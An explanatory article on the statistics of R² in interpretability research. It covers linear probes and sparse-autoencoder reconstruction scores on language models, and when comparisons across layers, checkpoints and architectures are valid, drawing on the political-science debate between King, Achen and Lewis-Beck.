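# When variance-explained scores can be compared across layers, checkpoints and architectures

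## What a variance-explained score measures

Variance explained is a score for how well one set of measurements predicts another. Statisticians call it the coefficient of determination, or R². A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score of 0 means the predictions do no better than guessing the average every time. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, use R² to find out what information a network holds and where. They often compare scores across the layers of a network, across moments in its training, or across different networks. These comparisons may not be meaningful, because every R² contains a fraction whose denominator can change from one score to the next, and this change is easy to miss in a plot.

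### Layers, activations, checkpoints and probes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. In Meta's 2023 Llama-2 models, the list has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, depending on the size of the model. Each layer adds its output to the list it received, so the numbers change but the length of the list stays the same. The activations for one token form a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the activations for a whole dataset form a cloud of points, with a different cloud at every layer.

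Training adjusts a network over many thousands of steps, and a checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one of them. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses 32 checkpoints for each of several Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI released with their training history. Twenty of the 32 are from before step 10,000, and the last is from step 143,000. Layer 8 is the same place in the network at every checkpoint, but its activations can change a great deal from one checkpoint to another.

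A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some chosen quantity from the activations. The best-known example here is from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran 39,585 names of places around the world through Llama-2, saved the activations at the last token of each name, and fitted a separate probe at every layer to predict latitude and longitude. Their probes used ridge regression, which picks the weights $W$ that minimize

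$$\lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2,$$

where $A$ is the table of activations, $Y$ holds the true coordinates, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. A probe with thousands of weights can memorize its training examples, which is why the penalty is there, and why Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probes on names they had kept out of the fit. At 60% of the depth of the largest model, R² was 0.911 for places around the world and 0.359 for places in New York City. A high score means that a linear formula can recover the coordinates from the activations. As Gurnee and Tegmark point out, it does not follow that the model itself uses them.

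### The score on five examples

Call whatever the probe predicts the target. For targets $y_i$ with mean $\bar y$, and predictions $\hat y_i$,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E}{V}, \qquad \text{where } E = \sum_i (\hat y_i - y_i)^2 \ \text{ and } \ V = \sum_i (\bar y - y_i)^2.$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared errors of the predictions. The denominator is the sum of the squared errors from guessing the mean every time, which is the total variation of the target. The example here uses five invented towns and a probe that predicts their latitudes. The last two columns show distorted versions of the probe's predictions. The first adds 20 degrees to each prediction, and the second doubles each prediction's distance from the mean, 30.

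| Town | True latitude | Prediction | Prediction + 20 | Prediction, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 15 | 35 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 35 | 55 | 40 |
| D | 40 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 250 | 2,250 | 1,000 |
| R² | | 0.75 | −1.25 | 0 |
| Squared correlation with the truth | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Guessing 30 for every town gives squared errors of 400, 100, 0, 100 and 400, or 1,000 in total. The probe's squared errors total 250, so R² is 1 − 250/1,000 = 0.75. The 1,000 depends only on the towns, so changing the probe or the layer it reads from doesn't alter it.

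The shifted predictions score below zero, which puzzles people who think of R² as a percentage. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample $R^2$*, treat the score on new data as a contest between two predictors: the model, and a rival that always guesses the average of the training data. A negative score means that the rival won. A least-squares fit with an intercept cannot lose on its own training data, since guessing the average is one of the options open to it, but on new data it can lose by any margin, and the score then runs from minus infinity to 1. (The rival has to estimate its average too. With $n$ training examples its expected squared error is $(n+1)/n$ times the variance of the target, a 20% surcharge for five towns and next to nothing for 39,585.)

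Negative scores occur in practice. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, predicted patients' length of stay from the activations of a model of medical records and got an R² of 0.673. They got −0.152 when they used one sparse recoding of the same activations instead.

The bottom row of the table is a different statistic. The squared correlation, r², measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the truth, and it ignores both the average level of the predictions and their scale. An identity gives the exact difference:

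$$R^2 = r^2 - \left(r - \frac{s_{\hat y}}{s_y}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar{\hat y} - \bar y}{s_y}\right)^2,$$

where $s_y$ and $s_{\hat y}$ are the standard deviations of the targets and the predictions (dividing by $n$). The middle term is the cost of predictions with the wrong spread, and the last term is the cost of a wrong average. For the shifted column the last term is 20²/200 = 2, which takes 0.75 down to −1.25. For the stretched column the middle term is 0.75, and nothing remains.

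The two statistics agree on the training data of an ordinary least-squares fit, because the fit forces the errors to be uncorrelated with the predictions. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, shows that the agreement ends once an analyst scores new cases or adds a ridge penalty, and that squared correlation then overstates accuracy when predictions are miscalibrated. For probes, Tipton's formulas give an expected gap of at most $1/(2n)$ when the ridge penalty is well chosen, the new cases come from the same population, and the expected R² is at least zero, which is negligible for a dataset of thousands. The gap can be large when the test cases come from a different population. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of the training data, the probe put that country's places in roughly the right position relative to other countries but in the wrong absolute position, much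 like the shifted column above.

Papers do not always make clear which statistic they report. In a cautionary 1985 note, the statistician Tarald Kvålseth listed eight formulas for R² and added a ninth of his own. *The Pitfalls of R-squared*, the guide to the kvr2 software package, which computes all nine, shows how much their results can differ. It fits a line, forced through the origin, to ten points that slope downward. One minus the error ratio, the formula used for the five towns, gives −8.22. Squared correlation gives 0.90. A third formula, which compares the errors with those of guessing zero instead of the mean, gives 0.93. Kvålseth generally preferred the first. The symbol used does not reliably identify the formula either. *Quantitative Structure–Reactivity Relationships for Synthesis Planning*, a chemistry paper, finds no universal convention on whether R² or r² stands for the correlation,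 and asks authors to specify which they mean.

### Predicting from activations and predicting the activations

Gurnee and Tegmark's R² is a decoding score, meaning that it measures how well the activations predict a fact about the world. The target can also be several numbers. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports an R² per layer for predicting eight probabilities, which are the beliefs an ideal observer would hold about a hidden state of the text.

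A reconstruction score instead treats the activations as the target and measures how well something else predicts them. The oldest method uses principal components. The first principal component, or PC1, is the direction along which the activations vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to PC1, and so on. Keeping only the first few gives an approximate copy of each point. The newer method is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An autoencoder has an encoder that turns the activations into a code and a decoder that turns the code back into activations, and it is trained to minimize the squared error between the copy and the original. Ordinary autoencoders use a code shorter than the input. In an SAE, as *Position* (2025) explains in its primer, the code can be longer than the input, but only a few of its entries can be nonzero at once. Researchers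 hope that each entry, or feature, will then stand for something a person can recognize. The SAEs of Sainsbury and colleagues turned 384 activations into 3,072 features, with 16 active at a time.

Write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the activations at layer $\ell$ on example $i$, and $\bar h^{(\ell)}$ for their mean. The two scores are:

| | Decoding score | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | $1 - \dfrac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i^{(\ell)})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$ | $1 - \dfrac{\sum_i \lVert h_i^{(\ell)} - \hat h_i^{(\ell)} \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i^{(\ell)} - \bar h^{(\ell)} \rVert^2}$ |
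| Variance in the denominator | The outside quantity's | The activations' own |
| Denominator at another layer, same examples | The same | Different |

The label $\ell$ appears only in the numerator on the left, but in both the numerator and the denominator on the right. Moving from layer 5 to layer 20 doesn't change the towns' latitudes, but it does change the activations, and their spread may be many times larger. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses the formula on the right and calls it explained variance. Other papers report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is one minus that score, though they do not all compute it in the same way.

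A high score in one direction is weak evidence of a high score in the other. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated activations of equal variance, and one of them equals latitude. A probe recovers latitude perfectly, so the decoding score is 1, but latitude predicts only that one activation, so the reconstruction score is 0.01. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) uses this point to argue against the common inference that a high decoding score shows a network is organized mainly around the quantity. The score is equally consistent with a network in which the quantity accounts for a small share of the variance.

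*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) measured both directions on small networks trained to predict random walks on a grid. Three numbers summarize a walk so far: the average displacement along each axis and the logarithm of the step count. In transformers, linear probes recovered all three after the first attention step, and the three numbers predicted the activations there with an R² of 0.86 to 0.99. In recurrent networks, probes could also recover the three numbers, but these accounted for only part of the activations. A study of decoding alone could have missed this difference between the architectures.

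The activations' variance can also be concentrated in a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found language models in which a few enormous activation values put up to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component (PC1). An SAE in such a model can explain 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance outside PC1.

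### Three kinds of comparison

The most common comparison is between layers of one model. Gurnee and Tegmark write that their representations "smoothly increase in quality throughout the first half of the layers" before they level off. That is a claim about decoding scores with one fixed set of targets. Sainsbury and colleagues make the corresponding claim about reconstruction. On outpatient records, the variance explained by their SAEs falls from 1.000 at the input layer to 0.848 at layer 6 and then recovers to 0.860 at the last, and they conclude that the layer-6 representations are "the most difficult to reconstruct sparsely". (On their intensive-care records the last layer scores 0.884, below layer 6 at 0.895, so the recovery there is less clear than they suggest.)

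Researchers compare checkpoints of one training run to support claims about learning. *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (2026) probes a network for position along one axis and finds that R² rises from 0.186 at step 1,000 to 0.401 at step 100,000, "indicating that spatial encoding develops with accumulated physical interaction". Those figures come from a single run, in which the score also fell at one point from 0.268 to 0.223. Across three runs, the final score averaged 0.295 ± 0.097. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes the same kind of claim using a different score, probe accuracy, to argue that information in a Pythia model becomes "far more linearly accessible over pretraining".

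The third kind compares different architectures. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility*, simulated a market of six assets and trained networks to forecast squared returns from past returns. The researchers knew the true volatility but did not give it to the networks. They probed the networks for it and concluded that R² "remains high across architectures". With one training objective, the median R² was 0.907 for a transformer and 0.899 for a plainer feed-forward network, a gap well within the variation between runs. With another objective, the medians were 0.879 and 0.803, and the interquartile ranges did not overlap.

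There are three main views on when R² scores can be compared. The strictest is that nobody should compare them across samples or models, because R² depends on both the size of the errors and the spread of the target. A more permissive view allows the comparison when the target and examples are the same, since the denominators are then equal and only the errors differ. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a raw probe score "has no fixed meaning" until it is compared with a floor, the score that simple inputs already achieve, and a ceiling, the highest score that the full input allows.

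## The case against comparing R² across samples and models

By 1991, R² was out of fashion among political scientists. *The R-Squared* (1991), Lewis-Beck and Skalaban's reply to the critics, opens with a list of them going back to 1977. These critics worked with surveys and elections, and they objected to colleagues who treated a high R² as evidence for a theory. But their main argument is a short piece of algebra that applies equally to a probe on a language model.

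### How the score depends on the spread of the inputs

Take one input $x$ and one target $y$, and suppose that a straight line relates them, with some noise:

$$y = a + bx + e.$$

The slope $b$ is how much $y$ rises when $x$ rises by one unit. The noise $e$ is everything about $y$ that $x$ does not predict. It averages zero, has variance $s^2$, and is uncorrelated with $x$. Variances of uncorrelated quantities add, and multiplying a quantity by $b$ multiplies its variance by $b^2$, so

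$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + s^2.$$

Someone who knows the line exactly will predict $a + bx$ and miss by $e$, for an average squared error of $s^2$. Dividing that by $\mathrm{Var}(y)$ and subtracting the result from one gives R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{s^2}{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + s^2} = \frac{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)}{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + s^2}.$$

The slope and the noise describe how $y$ depends on $x$. $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ only describes which values of $x$ are in the sample, but it affects R² just as much. With slope $b = 1$ and noise variance $s^2 = 1$, R² is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 when $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 0.25 and 1/2 = 0.5 when $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1, even though the line and the scatter around it are the same. In 1977, the political scientist Christopher Achen published two plots with these R² values. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, writes that the fit around the line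 is equally good in both plots and only the variance of $x$ differs.

Shalizi (2019), in *The Truth about Linear Regression*, derives the same formula and shows that R² goes to 0 as the variance of $x$ shrinks and to 1 as it grows, whatever the noise level. It is therefore hard to give particular values a fixed meaning, though people do. *Neuron-based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models* (2024) labels an R² below 0.3 "weak", one from 0.5 to 0.7 "strong" and anything higher "very strong". On that scale, Achen's first plot shows a weak relationship and his second a strong one.

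The formula has three ingredients, and they can offset one another. Williams (2015), in *Computing R2/Evils of R2*, works through some cases, four of which are here:

| Slope | Variance of the input | Variance of the noise | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 27 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 16 | 27 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 9 | 27 | 0.57 |

Suppose that $x$ is years of education and $y$ is income, and that the rows with slopes of 3 and 2 describe women and men. Each year of education adds less to a man's income than to a woman's. But if men vary enough in their education, their R² can be 0.70 against 0.57 for women, and a careless reader will conclude that education matters more for men. With a little less variation, both scores are 0.57, and the reader will conclude that there is no difference. Williams thinks R² has some use, since a low score can be a sign of poor measurement or a missing variable,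 but that anyone who reports a difference in R² between groups should explain which ingredient caused it.

In a 1977 textbook passage quoted in *The R-Squared*, Hanushek and Jackson had similarly warned readers to be "extremely cautious" in interpreting R², particularly when comparing models estimated on different data sets.

Researchers still compare R² across studies. The criminologists Weisburd and Piquero averaged the R² of linear models in articles from their field's top journal between 1968 and 2005. They found the average low and falling, and called it "troubling" that criminology was not producing models with more explanatory power. Torbjørn Skardhamar, a sociologist, objected in a letter that the statistician Andrew Gelman published on his blog as *Using trends in R-squared to measure progress in criminology??* Skardhamar read King as allowing comparisons only between models of the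 same outcome on the same data, which would rule out an average over four decades of unrelated studies. Gelman replied that R² can be a useful summary of a fitted model, but doubted that progress in criminology would raise it. One commenter asked whether the field had moved from data on groups to data on individuals, which alone could produce the decline because individuals are harder to predict.

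### Achen's replacement

In his 1982 book *Interpreting and Using Regression*, Achen wrote that R² "measures nothing of serious importance". He wanted analysts to drop it as a measure of fit and report the standard error of the regression instead:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{n - k - 1}},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $k$ the number of inputs. This is roughly the size of a typical error, in the target's own units. For the pair of samples with R² of 0.2 and 0.5, it is 1 both times, and the slope is 1 both times. Achen's complaint, in a passage that Kellermann, in *Fun with R2*, reproduces, was that R² is a "Mulligan Stew" of causal strength, goodness of fit and the variance of the input. He would measure causal strength with the slopes and goodness of fit with the standard error, and keep R² for describing the shape of the cloud of points.

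Some machine-learning researchers give milder advice. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that R² does not show how large the errors are, and recommends reading it alongside measures that do, such as the root mean squared error. For a latitude probe, this would mean also reporting the typical error in degrees. A reader can then compare an error of 8 degrees on one set of places with an error of 3 degrees on another without knowing how spread out each set was.

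But the standard error also changes with $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ unless the relationship is a straight line with equal noise everywhere. Shalizi generated data from a curve, $y = \sqrt{x}$, with noise of standard deviation 0.05, and fitted straight lines to different samples. R² was 0.92 with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, 0.77 with $x$ spread evenly between 2 and 3, and 0.70 with $x$ concentrated around 0.5. The best slope works out to about 0.80 for the first sample and 0.32 for the second, because the curve flattens. The standard error also falls, from about 0.07 to 0.05, because a straight line fits the flatter stretch better. Both of Achen's preferred statistics therefore depend on where the inputs lie when the data are curved. A linear probe often approximates something curved, so its error in degrees may not carry over to new places.

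The other difficulty with Achen's replacement, the standard error, is that it depends on units. Degrees of latitude mean the same thing at every layer, but activations have no natural unit. If an engineer multiplied one layer's activations by ten and divided the weights that read them by ten, the network would compute the same outputs, but the standard error of reconstructing that layer would be ten times larger. The standard error therefore works for decoding scores but helps little with reconstruction scores, where R² at least does not change with the units.

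### King's objections

In a 1986 article, King argues against three ways of reading R²: as the influence of $x$ on $y$, as a sign that the model is correct, and as a way to rank models. He concedes that R² is a rough guide for comparing two equations with the same dependent variable. Otherwise, he thinks other statistics are more useful. Slopes measure influence, standard errors show how precisely the slopes are estimated, and an F-test can check whether all the slopes are zero.

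Gelman's 2024 post, *This well-known paradox of R-squared is still buggin me*, gives an example of an input that has a low R² but a large influence. Two states are the same size, and Democrats consistently win 55% of the vote in one while Republicans consistently win 55% in the other. If we predict each person's vote, coded 0 or 1, from their state, the predictions are 0.45 or 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The votes have a standard deviation of 0.5, so R² is 0.05²/0.5² = 0.01. Yet a person's state determines which party governs them. Even if the margins were 70 to 30, R² would be only 0.16. Gelman's tentative explanation is that people usually care about aggregates, while R² divides by the variance of individuals. If the target were the winner in each state, the same input would predict it perfectly.

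A high R² does not show that a model is correct. Shalizi got his highest score, 0.96, when he pooled all his samples and fitted one straight line, which he says is not a good approximation anywhere in particular. The econometrician Arthur Goldberger, whom Kellermann also quotes, pointed out that the classical regression model does not require a high R², so a low R² is not evidence against the model.

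King also gives mock advice to readers who only want a big R². They can add inputs that closely resemble the target, or add and delete observations until the inputs vary more. The second trick works well on a small dataset of his with three points, (2, 5), (4, 5) and (4, 6). The best line through them is $y = 4.5 + 0.25x$, with an R² of 0.25. Adding a fourth point at (20, 9.5), exactly on the line, raises R² to 0.96 without changing the line or any of the errors. (King built the example to attack standardized coefficients, but with a single input R² is the square of that coefficient.) Someone probing for latitude could accidentally do the same by adding a few Antarctic research stations to a list of European towns.

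### Whether R² estimates anything

King's most radical objection is that R² does not estimate anything, because "there exists no relevant population parameter". A poll of 1,500 people estimates a fact about the whole country, but King thinks an R² from those 1,500 people describes only them.

His reason is that regression takes the values of $x$ as given and describes how $y$ behaves for each of them. That description includes the slope and the noise variance, but not $\mathrm{Var}(x)$. He considers whether $x$ and $y$ might both come from a joint distribution, in which case the sample correlation would estimate a population correlation. But he assumes that this distribution would have to be the bivariate normal, which is implausible for much political data because an input such as male or female cannot be normally distributed.

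Taken literally, the objection is wrong. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) defines a population R² for any number of inputs,

$$R^2 = \frac{\Sigma_{yx}\,\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_y^2},$$

where $\Sigma_{xx}$ holds the variances and covariances of the inputs, $\Sigma_{xy}$ and $\Sigma_{yx}$ hold their covariances with the target, and $\sigma_y^2$ is the target's variance. The definition needs these quantities to exist but doesn't need anything to be normal. With one input it reduces to the formula above. *Can we disregard the whole model?* (2019) calls the same parameter $P^2$, remarks that people rarely discuss it, and develops a test of whether it is below a chosen threshold. Hawinkel and colleagues provide confidence intervals for the out-of-sample score and a test of whether two such scores are equal, neither of which would make sense if the scores estimated nothing.

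These definitions all require the distribution of the inputs to be fixed first. *Nonparametric Assessment of Variable Selection and Ranking Algorithms* (2023) includes this requirement in its definition, which is the best that any predictor in a given class can do when the data come from one stated distribution. A post on explained variance, *X explains Z% of the variance in Y*, shows where the distribution enters. The unexplained fraction is the variance that remains in $y$ at each value of $x$, averaged over $x$ according to the probability of each value, and divided by the total variance of $y$. A different distribution of $x$ changes the weights in that average and usually the total variance as well. So a population with $\mathrm{Var}(x) = 0.25$ has a true R² of 0.2, and a population with $\mathrm{Var}(x) = 1$ has a true R² of 0.5. Each value is correct only for its own population.

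The share of variance that a set of predictors explains in a population is fixed, but the R² a fitted model achieves on new data also depends on how much data the analyst had for fitting. Tipton reanalyzed a study that predicted sociability from 1,821 measurements of phone use. The measurements explain an estimated 22% of the variance in the population, but a ridge regression trained on the available sample achieved an out-of-sample R² of only 0.088.

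King's objection still has some force when nobody can say what the population is. The population is obvious for a random sample of tokens from a named collection of text, but not for a list of place names that researchers compiled from a database. The spread of such a list depends on what the researchers chose to include, so an R² computed on it is specific to that list. Other researchers can compare their scores with it only if they use the same list.

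### Which claims about networks the critics would reject

Only part of King's case applies to probes, because the rest depends on his view of what regression is for. In *'Truth' Is Stranger Than Prediction, More Questionable Than Causal Inference* (1991), King argues that political scientists should mostly be estimating causal effects, and that prediction is very useful but seldom their concern. The whole purpose of a probe is prediction, and none of its weights has a meaning comparable to the effect of a year of education on income, so the advice to read the slopes instead of R² is not much use here. The warning about $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is still useful, because it holds whether the goal is prediction or causal inference.

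For a probe, a larger $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ with the same slope and noise means a more varied dataset passing through the same layer. Scaling up the activations would also change the slope. If one layer's activations are ten times another's and otherwise identical, the best slope is a tenth as large, so $b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the same and a least-squares probe gets the same R².

The table applies the arguments to claims of the kind that interpretability papers make. The numbers are invented.

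| Claim | Critics' verdict |
|---|---|
| "R² is 0.9 for world cities and 0.4 for streets in one city, so the layer encodes cities more accurately." | Rejected. The two sets differ in spread, and the error in degrees may be far smaller for the streets. |
| "Our model scores 0.8 and an earlier paper's model scored 0.7 on other data, so ours has the better map." | Rejected, by Hanushek and Jackson's warning. |
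| "R² is 0.75, so the layer represents latitude very strongly." | Rejected. The same line and noise can give any score between 0 and 1. |
| "R² is 0.9, so the model relies on latitude." | Rejected on any data. R² does not measure influence. |
| "R² is 0.01 for each token, so the layer barely registers the topic." | Rejected. Predictions for whole documents could still be accurate, as with the two states. |
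| "R² is 0.96, so the relationship is linear." | Rejected. Shalizi's curve gives the same score. |
| "The autoencoder explains 95% of the variance at layer 20 and 85% at layer 5, so its errors are smaller at layer 20." | Rejected. The layers are different targets with different variances. |
| "On the same places, R² is 0.6 at layer 5 and 0.8 at layer 20, so the probe's squared error is smaller at layer 20." | Allowed, under King's exception for identical targets. |

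The gap between Gurnee and Tegmark's scores for the whole world and for New York City does not show that the probe is worse at New York, although it may be. Statisticians have formulas that correct a score for a narrower range, but these formulas rest on their own assumptions.

The variance argument applies to comparisons across checkpoints or architectures when the examples come from each model's own behavior, such as text it has written or places it has moved to in a simulated world. Each checkpoint then has its own data distribution, so R² could rise during training just because later checkpoints produce more varied data. The argument does not apply when the models are all given the same examples and the probes predict the same target.

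## The case for comparing layers that predict the same target

King makes an exception for equations with different explanatory variables and "identical dependent variables". Probing several layers for latitude on one list of places fits this exception. The explanatory variables are the activations, which differ from layer to layer, and the dependent variable is latitude, which stays the same for each place. The case for comparing layers is stronger than King's "rough" guide suggests, because a short proof shows exactly what a higher score means.

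### The shared denominator

Suppose that researchers score probes at layers $a$ and $b$ on the same $m$ held-out examples. Write SSE for a probe's sum of squared errors and SST for the total variation of the target. Rearranging the definition of R² gives

$$\mathrm{SSE}_a = (1 - R^2_a)\,\mathrm{SST}, \qquad \mathrm{SSE}_b = (1 - R^2_b)\,\mathrm{SST}.$$

Dufour (1983) writes two regressions on one target in this way to derive significance tests from their R² values. Subtracting one equation from the other and dividing by $m$ gives

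$$\mathrm{MSE}_a - \mathrm{MSE}_b = (R^2_b - R^2_a)\,\mathrm{Var}(y),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $\mathrm{Var}(y)$ is SST divided by $m$. The variance is positive and is the same at both layers. So the layer with the higher R² always has the lower squared error, and the gap in R² times the variance of the target is the gap in error. The latitudes of the five invented towns have a variance of 200, and the probe that scored 0.75 has a mean squared error of 50. If a probe at another layer scored 0.90, its mean squared error would be 20, and the difference of 30 is 0.15 × 200.

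The proof requires R² to be defined as one minus the error ratio. If R² were the squared correlation instead, the stretched predictions for the five towns would score the same as the originals, even though their squared error is four times as large. The proof doesn't require a straight line, a normal distribution or a correct model.

The target also has to be the same set of numbers, not just the same subject. In a footnote to *What is R2 all about?*, Figueiredo Filho, Silva and Rocha fitted two versions of a model to records of mink and muskrat populations from 1850 to 1911. One version predicts a year's figure from the previous year's figure and a second input. The other first subtracts a multiple of the previous year's figure from the target, then predicts the remainder from the second input alone. The coefficient on the second input barely changes (0.0159 and 0.0174), but R² is 0.45 in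 one version and 0.13 in the other. Something similar could happen if one team probed for the year of a person's death and another probed for the logarithm of the number of years since.

Achen's preferred statistic, the standard error of the regression, cannot disagree with R² about the layers of one model. Its square is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{(1 - R^2)\,\mathrm{SST}}{n - k - 1},$$

and every layer of a given model has the same number of activations $k$, so a higher R² always goes with a lower standard error. On held-out data the natural counterpart is the root mean squared error, $\sqrt{(1-R^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}$, and the same argument applies. Figueiredo Filho and colleagues give a small example with 11 data points. Adding an input that they made up for the purpose raises R² from 0.667 to 0.809 and lowers the standard error from 1.237 to 0.993. They think that R² has almost no substantive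 meaning on its own, but they accept that the second model fits better.

### Lewis-Beck and Skalaban against King

The political scientists Michael Lewis-Beck and Andrew Skalaban defended R² in two articles, *When to Use R-Squared* (1990) and later *The R-Squared*, which appeared in the journal *Political Analysis*. They were answering Achen, who had proposed abandoning R² for the standard error, and King, who had said of the claim that a model explains some proportion of the variance that it is "not clear how this interpretation adds meaning." The journal printed replies from Achen and King.

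In *Stochastic Variation*, King (1991) hoped to reduce the disagreements with their article to "points of clarification". He thought the important issue was the role of systematic and stochastic variation in statistical models. Systematic variation is the part of the target that changes with the inputs, and stochastic variation is the remaining noise. R² is the systematic part as a share of the total, so the question is whether that share is worth knowing. In 1986 King had written that there is "nothing intrinsically or politically interesting" in how far points spread around a regression line. For readers who cared about forecasts, he recommended confidence intervals instead. In a separate 1991 exchange with Robert Luskin, who had also written about the uses of R², King conceded that Luskin had appropriately qualified several of his points.

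Political scientists kept arguing about which statistic to report, and Krueger and Lewis-Beck (2008) were still weighing R² against the standard error 17 years later in *Goodness-of-Fit*. But this dispute doesn't affect how layers rank, because both statistics put them in the same order, and King had already accepted same-target comparisons before Lewis-Beck and Skalaban wrote. King's lack of interest in the spread around the line is also hard to apply to probes, whose whole purpose is to predict.

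### Place and date probes in Llama-2

The defence covers comparisons like those in Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 study. They built six lists of names, including the world places. They took the world places from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and dropped those whose articles had fewer than 5,000 views over three years. Their list of historical figures contained the 350 most famous people to die in each decade between 1000 BC and AD 2000. For each list, they fitted a ridge probe at every layer of three Llama-2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and six smaller Pythia models, choosing the ridge penalty by cross-validation on the training names.

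The table gives the held-out R² of the Llama-2 probes at 60% of each model's depth. The last column, calculated from these scores, is the percentage by which $1 - R^2$ falls from the smallest model to the largest.

| Names | Number | Target | 7B | 13B | 70B | Cut in squared error, 7B to 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 25% |
| US places | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 32% |
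| New York City places | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 18% |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 23% |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 46% |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 42% |

Scores rose through the first half of the layers and plateaued from around the midpoint, fairly consistently across the six lists. Within one model and one list, the layers share everything the proof requires, and they have the same number of activations. So for these names, the squared error of the probes fell through the first half of the network and then roughly leveled off. For places, the score combines latitude and longitude in the same way at every layer, so a higher score still means a lower weighted error. Researchers in 2026 worked out how well simple inputs predict the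 same places, which affects how impressive 0.911 is but not which layer has the smaller error.

A study can also compare errors directly instead of using R². *More than Correlation* (2023) probed an older language model, DeBERTa-v2, for the coordinates of cities and found a lower regression loss at later layers than at earlier ones. On a fixed list of cities, a lower loss is equivalent to a higher R².

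Several of Gurnee and Tegmark's other comparisons also share a target. They put different prompts in front of the same names and found that asking for the location made little difference, while ten random tokens made the scores noticeably worse. The larger Llama-2 models scored higher than the smaller ones on every list, and Llama-2 scored much higher than Pythia, which they suspected was because Llama-2 had trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. These are sound comparisons of prediction error, but the probe on the largest Llama-2 model has twice as many inputs as the probe on the smallest, which complicates any conclusion about the models themselves. It is therefore mostly safe to compare scores between columns of the table, but not between rows, because the target changes from row to row.

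### Equal gaps are not equal gains

Suppose that R² rises from 0.50 to 0.75 between two layers of one model, and from 0.90 to 0.95 between two layers of another. The unexplained share falls from 0.50 to 0.25 in one case and from 0.10 to 0.05 in the other, so both steps halve the squared error. Yet one gap is five times the other. A difference in R² measures how much error a layer removes relative to the total variance of the target. To find what fraction of the remaining error it removes, divide the difference by the earlier layer's unexplained share:

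$$\frac{\mathrm{MSE}_a - \mathrm{MSE}_b}{\mathrm{MSE}_a} = \frac{R^2_b - R^2_a}{1 - R^2_a}.$$

Both measures are legitimate, but they can give very different impressions. Gurnee and Tegmark write that New York is where the largest model "has the best relative performance", and its R² there is 1.6 times the smallest model's, the highest ratio in the table. But its squared error on New York is only 18% lower than the smallest model's, the smallest reduction in the table. For songs, films and books, the R² gap between the two models is smaller (0.097, against 0.140 for New York), but the largest model's squared error is 46% lower.

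The same issue affects their test of whether the models represent space and time linearly. They compared the linear probes with small neural networks of 256 neurons, which can fit curves, and reported "minimal improvement" in R². The networks scored lower than the linear probes in 9 of the 18 combinations of model and list, but on world places they scored higher for all three models, by 0.015 to 0.020. Because the linear probes already scored around 0.9, those gains amount to 13% to 19% of their squared error. The improvement on world places is therefore hard to dismiss, even if the linear probe captures most of the world map.

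A plateau in R² also depends partly on the scale used. If every layer of a network removed a tenth of the error left by the previous layer, R² would be 0.65 after 10 layers, 0.88 after 20, 0.96 after 30 and 0.985 after 40. A plot of R² would show a fast climb followed by a plateau, although every layer removed the same proportion of the remaining error. Plotting $1 - R^2$ on a logarithmic scale would show a straight line instead. Scale probably doesn't explain away Gurnee and Tegmark's plateau, since they saw a similar pattern on lists where the scores stayed far below 1, such as New York. It would be a reasonable concern for a study that had only the world places.

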